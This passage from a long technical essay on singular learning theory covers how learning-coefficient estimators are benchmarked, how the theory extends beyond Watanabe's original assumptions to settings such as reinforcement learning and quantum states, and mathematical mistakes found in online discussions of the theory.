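*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) closed that gap with newer geometry. Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi had classified the optimal parameters of a deep linear network by the ranks of the products of its consecutive layers. For networks whose layers all have the same width, those ranks determine the local learning coefficient at any optimal point. Hitchcock and Hoogland thank Lehalleur for explaining these results and say his feedback on an earlier draft led to the way they treat different kinds of point.

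They compared five samplers: plain SGLD; RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, which adjust the step size separately for each weight, as the optimizers RMSProp and Adam do; and SGHMC and SGNHT, which add momentum. They ran each sampler on 100 problems per setting, with a million data points per problem. The networks had up to about 100 million weights for "special" points, where the learning coefficient is as small as possible. They had only about 10,000 for "generic" points, because finding the exact coefficient there meant solving a long series of integer optimization problems.

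Every sampler got the average right at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less from run to run. They were also better at ranking networks by their true learning coefficients, which is what matters to a researcher who only wants to know whether the LLC rose or fell during training. Their advantage was clearest at 10 million weights, smaller at 100 million and less certain at 100,000.

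Accuracy also depended on the type of point. In the small networks, SGLD was accurate at generic points but underestimated the learning coefficient at special ones, where more families of solutions cross. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD consistently overestimated it at generic points, and Hitchcock and Hoogland can't explain why. The two momentum methods did best across both types of point. The benchmark therefore doesn't identify a single best sampler. Nobody knows how the samplers compare at generic points in large networks.

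SGLD's failures are less surprising than its successes. With N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so for N > 1 the slope grows faster than the distance from the minimum. On K = w⁴, for example, gradient descent with step size 0.01 goes from w = 10 to −30 and then to 1,050. The usual convergence proofs for SGLD don't cover slopes that grow this fast. The sampler works in practice because it tends to stay near its starting point, but no theorem gives conditions under which it will.

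### Predicting transitions in a toy model

A different kind of test uses learning coefficients to predict what a model will learn. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), by Zhongtian Chen, Edmund Lau and colleagues, does this for a network that has to reconstruct its features from a smaller hidden layer. When the hidden layer has two dimensions, the network represents each feature as an arrow in the plane, and in some important solutions the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon.

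Chen and colleagues derived a closed formula for the loss and showed that these polygons are critical points, where the slope is zero. Each polygon has a loss and a local learning coefficient, so the free energy formula predicts which one the posterior favours at a given sample size. Their experiments supported these predictions, and gradient descent tended to move from simpler, less accurate polygons to more complex, more accurate ones.

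This connects the theory to learning in a way that the deep linear tests don't. But it is a weaker check on the estimator, since a prediction about the order of two transitions can succeed even if both coefficients are somewhat wrong. It also requires a model small enough that someone can list the important competing solutions in advance, which nobody can do for a language model.

### Statisticians who look the answer up

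Statisticians have had a similar division of labour for years. Factor analysis, one of their standard tools, explains the correlations among p measurements, such as scores on different tests, by a smaller number k of hidden factors. The analyst has to choose k, and BIC is unreliable for this because a model with two factors, for example, becomes singular when the data come from only one.

Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, give the exact learning coefficient. If the true distribution is a typical one with r factors, and the model has k of them, then

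$$\lambda = \frac{p(k+2) + r(p-k+1)}{4}, \qquad m = 1$$

A two-factor model of p = 10 measurements has 29 effective parameters, so BIC uses 14.5 whatever the true number of factors. The exact learning coefficient is also 14.5 if there are two factors, but it is 12.25 if there is one and 10 if there are none.

Suppose the true model has one factor. The one-factor model is then regular and has λ = 10. BIC's penalty for adding a second factor is 4.5 log n, but the correct penalty is 2.25 log n. With a sample of 1,000 people, BIC's penalty is 31 instead of 16. BIC will still reject an unnecessary second factor, but the excess penalty can also lead it to reject one that is real but weak.

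The correct penalty depends on r, which is what the analyst is trying to find out. Mathias Drton and Martyn Plummer addressed this circularity in their 2017 paper *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models*. Their criterion calculates the score of a k-factor model under each possible r up to k and averages the results, giving more weight to values of r whose own models score well. Each score depends only on that model and the smaller ones, so the computer can start with zero factors and work upward.

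The criterion is available in R, with the coefficients for factor analysis built in. Users supply the data and a list of candidate models, and don't have to work with blow-ups. Drton and colleagues needed blow-ups for their proof, but only the simplest kind, along subspaces where some of the coordinates are zero. The proof requires fluency with an established technique but no new theorem about resolution.

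A user does need to know what "typical" means in the formula. Drton and colleagues show that for one-factor models, some special distributions have smaller learning coefficients than the formula gives. The user can't learn from the software whether the true distribution is one of these.

### Where exact values run out

Exact values are known for only a few other families, including some mixture models, Boltzmann machines and Bayesian networks. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) covers deep linear networks and networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, so the known cases include some nonlinear networks, but only shallow ones. Furman and Lau wrote in 2024 that nobody had calculated a learning coefficient for a deep nonlinear network. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas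 and Tsukahara, 2026) surveys known results and doesn't list one either. There appears to be no published exact value for a transformer of practical size.

General-purpose software is far from filling the gap. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues present what they believe is the first algorithm that always finds the exact local coefficient of a polynomial in two variables. It computes the coefficient from the Newton polygon, and when terms cancel, as in (a − b)², it first changes coordinates to remove the cancellation. The older version of this procedure would never finish in some cases, which they identify and handle separately. Their method also works for a network with many layers if the layers share the same two weights.

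With more variables, people still combine software with judgment. Fadinger-Held and Windisch (2026), in *Estimation of Calculation Errors and Resolution of Singularities*, study the school mathematics mistake of averaging a car's kilometres per litre over several fill-ups instead of dividing the total distance by the total fuel. The learning coefficient measures how often the wrong method gives nearly the right answer. Fadinger-Held and Windisch used a computer algebra system to find the coefficient for two, three and four fill-ups, and had to conjecture the rest. Each fill-up adds two variables, and their computer could handle no more than eight. Aoyagi's formula handles 100 million because she found a pattern that holds at every size.

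So somebody had to do the geometry, but only once for each family, and an experimenter can then evaluate the formula with a short program. The experimenter still has to understand that a global learning coefficient is the minimum of the local ones, as the change from Furman and Lau's test to Hitchcock and Hoogland's shows. The program would have returned the same number for either test, and only someone who knew this fact could see that it might be the wrong number to compare with.

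### Trusting an estimate without an answer key

A good result on deep linear networks makes it less likely that an estimate elsewhere is wrong because of a bug or the number of weights. It is weaker evidence that the estimator handles unfamiliar kinds of singularity. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that in a deep linear network the learning coefficient λ is always half the local codimension, which is the number of independent directions that lead away from the best parameters. In general, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ. For K = w⁴ there is one such direction, so half the codimension is 1/2, but λ is 1/4. A sampler could pass every deep linear test and still misestimate λ at singularities like this one.

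Researchers can test for that without any algebraic geometry. A sum of 1,000 terms of the form w⁴, each in its own variable, has a λ of 250, while half the codimension is 500. Mixing the variables with a smooth, invertible change of coordinates makes the problem look less artificial and leaves λ unchanged. The result wouldn't closely resemble a neural network, but it would cover a case that deep linear networks leave out.

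Tuning is a more immediate concern. When Hitchcock and Hoogland compared special and generic points, they gave each sampler the step size that had been most accurate on average, which they could identify only because they knew the true learning coefficients. Nobody can do this for a language model, so they see an advantage in how RMSPropSGLD fails. When its step size is too large, its estimates jump far above d/2, the maximum possible learning coefficient, or the run returns no number. They saw the same behaviour in an attention head of a four-layer transformer, where plain SGLD could return a plausible but inaccurate estimate without warning.

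Real language models also don't meet conditions that the tests satisfy. The benchmark starts from exactly optimal weights, and its model can represent the true function. A trained language model is seldom at a minimum and can't exactly represent the distribution its data come from. An accurate result on a deep linear network wouldn't have revealed how far SGLD moved from the trained weights in Ji and colleagues' experiments.

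An estimate of, say, 72 for part of a transformer is therefore hard to trust as an absolute number. A claim that the LLC rose between two checkpoints is easier to defend if the rise persists over a range of step sizes and with a second sampler, because an error that affects both checkpoints equally will cancel. But the errors may not be equal, because SGLD's error in the benchmark depended on how degenerate the point was, and researchers expect degeneracy to change during training.

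## New theorems beyond Watanabe's original setting

Watanabe's early theorems assume that the model can represent the true distribution exactly and that every data point comes from that distribution. Many problems researchers now want to study break one of these assumptions. A language model only approximates the distribution of text, and an agent that learns from rewards collects its own data with a policy that keeps changing. Several groups have proved versions of the theory for cases like these, and their proofs show whether the obstacle was in the algebraic geometry or elsewhere. A proof can use an existing geometric theorem unchanged, adapt it to a new problem, or require a new one.

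### Models that cannot represent the truth

Suppose no parameter reproduces the true distribution q, and call the closest distribution in the model p₀. For a parameter w, let

$$f(x,w) = \log p_0(x) - \log p(x|w)$$

This is how much worse w does than p₀ on the data point x. Its average over q is K(w), so the total over n data points has mean nK(w) and standard deviation at most √(n E[f²]). Watanabe's proof works only if the fluctuations around this mean shrink fast enough, along with K, as w approaches the best parameters, which always happens when q is realizable.

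Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, gave a condition that covers many unrealizable cases. He calls the pair of truth and model renormalizable if some constant A > 0 satisfies

$$L(w) - L(w_0) \ge A\,D(p_0\,\|\,p_w)$$

for every w whose distribution p_w is close to p₀, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In words, moving away from p₀ must raise the loss at least in proportion to the change in the distribution. If q is realizable, the two sides are equal with A = 1. Regular models also meet the condition. A singular model of an unrealizable truth may or may not.

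In later work Watanabe uses the condition called relatively finite variance,

$$\mathbb{E}[f] \ge c_0\,\mathbb{E}[f^2]$$

for some c₀ > 0, with both averages over q. The two conditions are closely related. When p_w is near p₀, the divergence D(p₀‖p_w) is about half the average of f², except that this average is over p₀ instead of q. So both conditions require K to be at least a constant times the typical size of f², and they differ only in the distribution used to measure that size. If the ratio q/p₀ stays between two positive constants, each condition implies the other near the best parameters.

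One step of the proof needs both the standard resolution of singularities and renormalizability, the inequality Watanabe added. Hironaka's theorem turns K into a product of powers, u^(2k), and the inequality then limits the average of f² to a constant times u^(2k). An analytic function that shrinks this fast must have u^k as a factor, so the noise can safely be divided by √K, as in the original proof.

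He also gives an example where the condition fails. The true distribution is a standard normal in the plane, and the model is a normal distribution with the same variance and mean (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)). The squared distance from the mean to the origin is a⁴ + 1, so a = 0 gives the best fit and K = a⁴/2. As a moves away from zero, the mean moves by about a, so D(p₀‖p_a) is about a²/2. For small a, this is far larger than K, so no constant A works.

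With n data points, moving the parameter to a raises the expected loss by na⁴/2, while the noise can lower the loss by about √n|a|. The two effects balance when |a| is around n^(−1/6), where both are of order n^(1/3). On average, the noise lowers the free energy by about 0.49n^(1/3), or 11 at n = 10,000. The usual complexity term, with λ = 1/4, would be only 2.3. Watanabe finds that the excess error on new data falls like n^(−2/3) in this example instead of 1/n.

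One part of the theory still holds here. WAIC, Watanabe's criterion for comparing models, estimates the error on new data by adding a correction to the training error, and that correction is still the right size. He derives it from a Taylor expansion, and in the renormalizable case he uses algebraic geometry only to show that the remainder is small enough to ignore.

### When several distributions tie for best

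Both conditions also fail when two different distributions in the model are equally close to the truth. A model with two parameters shows how much this matters. Let the truth again be a standard normal distribution in the plane, and let the model be a normal distribution with the same variance, centred at

$$(1+v^2)(\cos t,\ \sin t)$$

The centre can lie anywhere on or outside the unit circle. The loss gap is K = v² + v⁴/2, which is zero when the centre is on the circle (v = 0), whatever the angle t. Every point on the circle therefore minimises the loss, but different points give different distributions.

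Resolution of singularities is unnecessary here because K is already v² times a positive function. This gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1, so λ log n is 4.6 at n = 10,000. The problem comes entirely from the noise. The average difference in log loss between two points on the circle is zero, but the average squared difference is the squared distance between them, which can be as large as 4, so no constant c₀ can satisfy the inequality.

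On an actual sample, the angles no longer fit equally well. The average of the data is slightly off the origin, and the centre that points in the same direction fits best. If S is the sum of the data points, the total log likelihood at angle t equals its average around the circle plus the component of S in that direction. At the best angle, this component is the length of S, whose mean is √(π/2) times √n, or about 1.25√n. At n = 10,000 the free energy is therefore about 125 lower than it would be without this effect, while the term λ log n adds only 4.6.

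Even if the new term is absorbed into nLₙ(w₀) by taking w₀ to be the point on the circle that best fits the sample, λ is still the wrong coefficient for log n. Near the best angle, the log likelihood falls off with a curvature of order √n, so the posterior concentrates on an arc with a width of order n^(−1/4). At n = 10,000, the posterior standard deviation of the angle is about 5 degrees. This concentration adds (1/4) log n to the free energy, which raises the total coefficient to 3/4, although the volume of good parameters still has exponent λ = 1/2.

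Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, proved a general theorem for finitely many tied distributions. To leading order, the expected free energy is

$$\mathbb{E}[F_n] \approx nL(w_0) - \mu\sqrt{n}$$

Here μ is the expected maximum of a set of correlated Gaussian variables, one for each tied distribution. The smaller log n and log log n terms remain, but with averages over the tied distributions in place of λ and m, each distribution weighted by the probability that it fits the sample best. For two tied distributions, μ is √(V/2π), where V is the variance of the difference between their log densities. If the model above contained only small neighbourhoods of two opposite points on the circle, V would be 4 and the new term would be about 80 at n = 10,000. Allowing the whole circle raises it to 125.

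Their numerical example uses a curve that rises, stays flat and then falls. The model is a single S-shaped curve, which can follow either the rise or the fall but not both, so it has two best fits that are mirror images. They simulated samples of 100 to 600 points, averaging over at least 10,000 datasets at each size. The gap between the simulated free energy and the formula stayed roughly constant as the sample size grew, as the theorem predicts.

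The proof divides the parameter space so that each piece contains only one of the tied distributions. Watanabe's existing results, including the resolution, then apply to each piece. Combining the pieces takes the central limit theorem and some inequalities. For infinitely many tied distributions, Nagayasu and Watanabe point to methods from probability and statistics for approximating or bounding the maximum of a Gaussian process. This extension would therefore have been hard without knowledge of Gaussian processes, but a probabilist could have cited the geometry.

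According to the theorem, Bayesian prediction has a lower expected error than the best single parameter, by about μ/(2√n). In the circle example, the difference is 0.006 at n = 10,000. This happens because the posterior averages over a short arc, and the average of the points on an arc lies slightly inside the circle, closer to the true centre than any single parameter.

### Learning from rewards

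Elliott and colleagues faced a similar problem in reinforcement learning, in a paper first released in January 2026 and revised in November. A parameter w determines a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The loss is the regret G(w), the amount by which the policy's expected return falls short of the best achievable. A data point is a trajectory, the full record of one episode. Its score g is the best expected return from its starting state minus the return it received. They assume that the model contains an optimal policy.

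The agent gathers trajectories with one policy and has to evaluate others, so the average score doesn't estimate the regret of a new policy. Elliott and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each score by the trajectory's probability under the new policy and dividing by its probability under the old one. If the old policy took the recorded actions with probability 0.5 and the new one would take them with probability 0.25, the score is halved. The environment's probabilities cancel, so the correction doesn't require them. The weighted average Gₙ then replaces Lₙ in the posterior and the free energy.

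The trajectories are independent, but they come from different distributions because the old policy changes during training, so the usual central limit theorem doesn't apply. Elliott and colleagues use Lyapunov's version, which allows the distributions to differ as long as no small group of terms dominates the sum. They also have to show that the noise converges as a random function of w, and not just at each w separately. Their argument assumes that the policies collecting the data converge to one that isn't optimal, whereas in practice engineers hope they converge to an optimal one.

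The new condition requires that no possible trajectory earn more, by luck, than the optimal expected return from its starting state. Every score g is then at least zero. Since an optimal policy has an average score of zero, all of its scores must be zero. The noise therefore disappears at an optimal policy, and near one it shrinks fast enough for the usual coordinates to work. The condition holds whenever the environment is deterministic and the model contains an optimal policy.

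For example, an agent might choose between a certain payment of 1 and a coin flip that pays 0 or 2. Both choices have an expected return of 1, so every policy has zero regret, but a winning flip has a score of −1, which violates the condition. If a policy that chooses each option half the time collects 10,000 episodes, the weighted total score for always gambling has a standard deviation of √20,000, about 141, while the total for never gambling is zero. The data will therefore usually favour one of these two equally good policies by a large margin, as they favour one angle on the circle. Elliott and colleagues suggest that a theory without their condition might build on the work of Nagayasu and Watanabe.

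Their condition covers optimal policies. In stagewise learning, training also pauses at suboptimal policies, and for those they assume a version of relatively finite variance that has to be checked in each case. They add that the formula holds at every local minimum without this assumption when the exact regret G replaces Gₙ, and that their estimator targets this version.

The theory was tested with a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner, but otherwise it could be anywhere on the grid. The table gives LLC estimates averaged over 25 training runs.

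| Stage | Behaviour | Mean LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese when it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

The regret fell sharply at each transition while the estimated LLC rose, as the free energy formula predicts for a posterior as the amount of data increases. This agreement is encouraging but only qualitative. With some settings, the agent skipped the second stage. The LLC estimate also drifted down late in the third stage, when the policy was hardly changing, which Elliott and colleagues attribute to training finding simpler representations of the same behaviour.

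The geometry is Hironaka's theorem in its usual form, with a small change of variable for optima on the edge of the parameter space. Citing the theorem was not enough, because the result also needed a condition under which coordinates chosen for G simplify the weighted estimate Gₙ too. Finding this condition requires knowing exactly what the coordinates do in Watanabe's proof.

### Quantum states

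In *Statistical inference for quantum singular models*, Yano, Maeda and Yamamoto (2024) extended the theory to estimating a quantum state from repeated measurements. They wanted a version of WAIC that measures how close the estimated state is to the true one, not just how well it predicts the outcomes of the measurements actually made.

This means working with two losses. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the distributions of measurement outcomes and determines the posterior. The quantum relative entropy compares the states and determines the error. Yano and colleagues therefore need coordinates in which both losses are products of powers. Hironaka's theorem provides these when applied to the product of the two losses. This is a real adaptation but a familiar type, since Watanabe applied the theorem to the product of K and the prior in much the same way.

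Yano and colleagues describe a different step as the most significant challenge: finding a quantum equivalent of the likelihood ratio, which statistical theory depends on. Physicists haven't settled on one, so the team built theirs from classical shadows, a technique from quantum information theory that turns measurement results into a simple estimate of the state.

### A bound on the length of programs

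Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect the learning coefficient to an older measure of simplicity. The Solomonoff distribution M gives each string of bits the probability that a universal computer prints it, at the start of its output, when it runs on a program made of random coin flips. Strings with short programs get high probabilities, and −log M is roughly the length of the shortest description. Murfet had argued in 2024 that the Bayesian posterior doesn't simply prefer short descriptions. The new theorem puts the two kinds of simplicity into one inequality:

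$$-\log M(X_1\cdots X_n) \le nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1)$$

The idea is to write a program that imitates the statistical model. It uses some of its random bits to draw a parameter from the prior and the rest to generate data from that parameter. The probability that it prints a given dataset is then the integral in the free energy, and M is at least a constant times that probability.

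A parameter has infinitely many digits, and one fixed program has to work for every sample size, so Troiani and Murfet let the program choose the parameter gradually. In their two-parameter example, it generates the first data point from the centre of a square of possible parameters. Before the second point it picks a quadrant at random, and before the third it narrows the choice to 1/64 of the square. They schedule these choices so that rounding changes the log probability of the t-th data point by at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, or about 1.6, however much data there is, so the program's probabilities match the integral to within a factor of about 5.

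Everything up to this point concerns computability and sums that approximate integrals. The last step uses Watanabe's theorem to give the size of the integral, and it is the only step that depends on algebraic geometry. A reader who accepts the free energy formula can check the whole argument without knowing what a resolution of singularities is.

The result is only an upper bound, and it can be far from tight. If a computer can calculate the best parameter w₀, a program can contain it, and the number of bits this takes doesn't grow with n. With λ = 72 and a million data points, λ log n is about 1,435 bits, so if someone can specify w₀ in fewer bits, the hard-coded program gives the better bound. The theorem therefore shows that λ log n bits are enough to make up for not knowing the parameter, but not that the shortest program needs that many.

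### Noisy gradient descent on the set of best parameters

Larsson studied how a noisy gradient method moves after it has reached the set of best parameters, which the free energy formula doesn't describe. He considered Langevin diffusion, in which a parameter follows the slope of a loss V while random noise pushes it equally in all directions. As the slope becomes strong compared with the noise, the parameter's motion becomes confined to the set where V = 0.

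The loss V = a²b⁴ illustrates the main effect. Its zeros are the two axes of the plane. Away from the origin, the LLC is 1/2 on the axis a = 0 and 1/4 on the axis b = 0. A parameter that starts on the axis a = 0 at height b can move sideways only until V is no longer negligible, so it stays in a channel whose width is proportional to 1/b². The channel widens toward the origin, and random motion is more likely to lead into the wider part. This produces an average drift of −2/b, which becomes so strong near the origin that the parameter always gets there. It then moves onto the axis b = 0 and, in the limit, never returns. The LLC therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/4 while the loss stays the same.

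School algebra is enough to find the width of the channel in this example. In general, the zeros of V can form a complicated set with pieces of many dimensions. Larsson uses Hironaka's coordinates to find the width near each piece. Earlier work had used the resolution only to find the rate at which volume shrinks, but he also needed it to find how the remaining volume is distributed along the piece. He then uses Dirichlet forms, which describe a random motion by an energy-like integral instead of an equation for its path.

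Of these extensions, this one uses geometry most heavily, but its main gap is in probability. Larsson proves that the integrals converge on each piece, which identifies what the limiting motion should be, but leaves open whether the actual motion converges to it. He also hasn't joined the motions on different pieces into one process. His method doesn't yet cover noise that depends on direction and position, as it does in ordinary gradient descent. He reports using AI tools to proofread, to occasionally suggest arguments, and to help him learn some of the material, so at least part of what he needed was new to him.

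### Complexity without a posterior

Muta and Imaizumi wanted to connect λ to generalization for people who don't use Bayesian methods. Their theorem that the rank of the Hessian is at most 2λ has a short proof. At a minimum where the Hessian has rank r, a result called the splitting lemma provides coordinates in which the loss gap is

$$x_1^2 + \cdots + x_r^2 + h(x_{r+1},\ldots,x_d)$$

where h has no quadratic part. The squares contribute r/2 to the learning coefficient and h can't contribute a negative amount, so λ is at least r/2. The splitting lemma is a refinement of completing the square. It belongs to singularity theory, but its proof uses calculus and no blow-ups. Muta and Imaizumi note that an earlier paper had sketched the idea in a footnote.

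Their second theorem concerns covering numbers, a standard tool for bounding the difference between training error and error on new data. The covering number is how many balls of radius τ one needs to cover a family of functions. For the loss functions that a model produces near a best parameter, they prove a bound of the form

$$\left(1 + \frac{C}{\tau-\rho}\right)^{2\lambda}$$

for every τ above some positive number ρ. Classical bounds usually have an exponent that grows with the number of parameters, which makes them useless for large networks. Here the exponent is 2λ, which can be much smaller.

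The theorem applies only to τ above ρ, which limits what one can conclude from it, because covering numbers are most informative at small radii. The proof also relies mainly on the quadratic part of the loss, so the learning coefficient seems to enter mostly as an upper bound on the Hessian's rank. The rank itself might give a sharper exponent, since for the cusp (x² − y³)² the rank is 0 but 2λ is 5/6. The theorem therefore makes little use of what distinguishes λ from ordinary curvature.

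### Where the difficulty lay

| Extension | Main new step | Use of algebraic geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Watanabe, unrealizable truths | An inequality between loss and divergence | Adapted |
| Nagayasu and Watanabe, tied optima | The maximum of Gaussian variables | Cited |
| Elliott and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Limit theorem for changing policies, condition on returns | Adapted |
| Yano and colleagues, quantum states | A substitute for the likelihood ratio | Adapted |
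| Troiani and Murfet, Solomonoff distribution | One program for every sample size | Cited |
| Larsson, Langevin diffusion | Convergence of Dirichlet forms | Adapted |
| Muta and Imaizumi, Hessian rank and covering numbers | Splitting off the quadratic part | Cited |

None of these extensions needed a new theorem about resolution of singularities. In most of them the hard part was probability or analysis, and in two it was computability or quantum information. Someone who wants to extend the theory to a new kind of data would probably benefit more from a course on empirical processes than from a second course in algebraic geometry.

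But several of the new conditions exist because of the geometry. Renormalizability makes f divisible by u^k, and the condition on returns makes Hironaka's coordinates for the regret also work for its estimate. A researcher who treated the resolution as a black box could still have applied these conditions, but would have had little idea which ones to look for. Adapting the theory this way takes the second of the three depths of knowledge, which is following the proof closely enough to see where it would fail.

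The sample is also biased toward problems that existing geometry can handle, because a theorem that required a new kind of resolution would be harder to prove and so less likely to appear on the list. New geometry appears in exact calculations for particular models, such as Lehalleur and Rimányi's classification of optimal parameters in deep linear networks. Future work may rely more on geometry. Elliott and colleagues, whose own new steps were mostly in probability, think that studying the geometry of degenerate critical points is a promising way to understand real reinforcement learning, and they name the tools of algebraic geometry as one way to do it.

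## Mistakes, and what it took to catch them

Mistakes are evidence about what people need to know, because catching them may require algebraic geometry, ordinary calculus, probability or experience with samplers. The cases below come from online discussions, an introductory series, successive versions of a research paper and Watanabe's textbook.

### A model with two weights

In the discussion under Erdil's 2023 post, a commenter tried to show that the theory goes beyond Erdil's counting argument. The commenter's model has two weights, a and b, and predicts abx from the input x. The right answer is always zero, so the loss is a²b². Every point on the two axes is optimal and gives the same function. The commenter said the theory implies that gradient descent is more likely to end at the origin, where the axes cross.

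Erdil agreed that the origin is special. He argued that its effective dimension is much higher than that of the other optimal points, because the Hessian vanishes only there. The learning coefficients don't support this.

| Point | Set of best parameters nearby | Rank of the Hessian | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | One smooth line | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | Two crossing lines | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |

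Only the multiplicity differs, so the posterior gives a small disc around the origin more mass than a disc of the same size elsewhere on an axis, by a factor that grows like log n. If the learning coefficients had differed, the factor would have grown like a power of n.

The region of the unit square where ab is at most some small η shows how weak this preference is. The region has area η(1 + log(1/η)). The corner square of side √η contributes η, and the two strips along the axes contribute the rest. Since n data points are only enough to distinguish losses that differ by about 1/n or more, the relevant η is about 1/√n. The table gives the share of the region inside two boxes at the corner.

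| Data points | η | Box of side 0.1 | Box of side 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁻³ | 42% | 0.01% |
| 10¹² | 10⁻⁶ | 69% | 7% |
| 10²⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 84% | 52% |

The commenter was right about which way the posterior leans, but it would take about 10³⁹⁹ data points before 99% of the region was in the larger box.

Erdil tried to confirm the special role of the origin with a calculation. He laid a grid of spacing ε over the weights and counted the points where the product of the weights is close enough to zero to round to it. He found about η/ε² points in the corner, and about η/(kε²) points where a grid line at distance kε along an axis crosses the region. Both counts are right for a fine grid. But when he added up the lines outside the corner, he got a total of order √η/ε, which is only the size of the first term. The sum of 1/k is a logarithm, so the correct total for the two arms outside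 the corner is about (η/ε²) log(1/η). With η = 0.01 and ε = 0.0001, the corner has about a million points. Erdil's formula gives about 1,000 for the arms, but the correct number is about 4.6 million.

He also took the limit in the wrong direction. He let η/ε² go to zero, which makes the grid much coarser than the corner. The only grid points left in the region then lie exactly on the axes, spread evenly along them, and the origin has no special weight.

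Anyone who can integrate 1/t could have caught the first of these mistakes. Someone who knew the theory could also have caught it by comparing λ and m at the two points. Neither Erdil nor the commenter did either calculation in their exchange.

Later in the discussion, Erdil estimated volumes from the Hessian. For a Hessian of rank r in d dimensions, he assumed that the loss grows quadratically in r directions and cubically in the other d − r, which gives a volume exponent of r/2 + (d − r)/3. But a cubic term changes sign, so the loss would fall below its minimum on one side. The first term that can appear in those directions is usually quartic. Replacing 3 with 4 gives the correct exponent of 1/2 at the origin, but it gives 3/4 on the axes, where the true value is also 1/2, because one direction there is completely flat. Calculus is enough to catch the cubic mistake, but the problem with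 the repaired rule is easier to suspect after seeing examples in which the Hessian's rank doesn't determine λ, which people usually meet while learning the theory.

One participant, Erdil, did catch a mistake immediately. Another commenter had claimed that the Hessian isn't defined where the lines cross. Erdil corrected this using only one of the theorem's hypotheses, that the loss is analytic, which means the Hessian always exists. Erdil also gave x²y² as an example in which the Hessian is zero at the crossing. The commenter conceded the point.

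### Constant loss and constant functions

Liam Carroll's introductory series, *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, drew more careful questions. One reader asked whether a model's function must stay the same along a curve in parameter space where the loss is constant. Carroll answered that it must if the true distribution is realizable and the curve consists of zeros of K. He doubted this was true elsewhere but said he would have to think harder about it.

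His doubt was justified. Suppose the model is a normal distribution in the plane with mean (a, b), and the true mean is (0, 0). Then K = (a² + b²)/2, which is constant on every circle around the origin, although each point on the circle gives a different distribution. The circle for K = 0 is a single point. In general, two distributions are equal if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is zero, but many different distributions can have the same positive divergence from the truth. When the truth is unrealizable, several parameters can therefore tie for the best fit and still give different distributions.

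The distinction matters for measurements during training, when the loss is well above its minimum. Changing a network's weights in some direction may improve its predictions on some inputs and worsen them on others, leaving the average loss unchanged. The local learning coefficient counts this as freedom, though the weights are not redundant. The divergence that Ji and colleagues used avoids the problem for the inputs they tested, because it is zero only if the predictions haven't changed. One example and a basic fact about divergences are enough to show this.

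Carroll thought that the evidence, the integral Zₙ inside the free energy, factored over the data points because they are independent. Using material from a first course in probability, the same reader replied that they are independent only once the parameter is known, since earlier data points carry information about it. For example, if every bias of a coin is equally likely beforehand, the probability of heads on one toss is 1/2, but the probability of two heads in two tosses is 1/3, not 1/4. If the evidence did factor, the expected free energy would be exactly proportional to n, and there would be no λ log n term for the theory to explain.

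The reader also found a typing error in a volume formula for λ by working through it by hand and getting an answer that made no sense. Carroll's replacement, as typed in his reply, was 2 log(V(aε)/V(ε))/log a in the limit of small ε. This has an extra factor of two, which shows up in the simplest possible model, K = w², where the formula gives 1. That is 2λ, the effective number of parameters, while λ itself is 1/2.

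Another question was about vocabulary, and some geometry helps with it. The commenter under Erdil's post said that (0, 1) is not a singularity in the theory's sense, because the set of best parameters is a smooth line there. Carroll told his reader that every zero of K counts as a singularity of K, even the single optimum of a regular model, because the slope is zero there. The commenter's definition is about the shape of a set, while Carroll's is about the function that defines it. An introductory course in algebraic geometry teaches this distinction early, and without it the two explanations seem to contradict each other.

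### Generalization and statistical criteria

*DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam’s Razor*, another post in Carroll's series, argues that a singular model always generalizes better than a regular model with the same number of parameters, because its λ is smaller. This leaves out the loss at each model's best parameter. Suppose two models have 100 parameters each. The regular one has λ = 50 and can represent the truth exactly, while the singular one has λ = 20 but its lowest possible loss is 0.01 above the regular model's.

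| Data points | Excess loss, regular model | Excess loss, singular model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.012 |

The singular model wins with the smaller dataset and loses with the larger one. The post's formula contains both terms, so a reader can find the problem by plugging in numbers.

Joar Skalse's 2023 criticism also concerned the theory's account of generalization, and his scepticism has some force. A small λ limits the extra error from not knowing the best parameter, but the best parameter may still be poor. The posterior also may not prefer a simple function, as the lookup-table model of Lau and colleagues showed. Answering the criticism would require explaining why, in real networks trained on real data, the functions with small learning coefficients tend to be useful, and calculating λ more accurately wouldn't explain that.

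The post also calls WAIC "an empirically measurable form of the WBIC". But WAIC estimates the loss on new data and WBIC estimates the free energy, and a statistician can measure both. Someone who confused them might use a criterion designed to compare evidence when choosing a model for its predictions, a mistake that takes knowledge of statistics to avoid.

The post also contains an arithmetic error. It compares polynomials fitted to the same data and correctly gives the degree-15 polynomial 16 parameters, but the BIC score it reports, 87.22, includes a penalty for only 15. The correct score is about 89.3. The polynomial comes last either way, so there was little reason for anyone to check.

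### Revisions to the reinforcement learning paper

Specialists make mistakes too. Elliott and colleagues changed both the statement of the theory and the description of the estimator between an earlier version of their reinforcement learning paper and the November 2026 version.

| Earlier version | November version | What exposes the problem |
|---|---|---|
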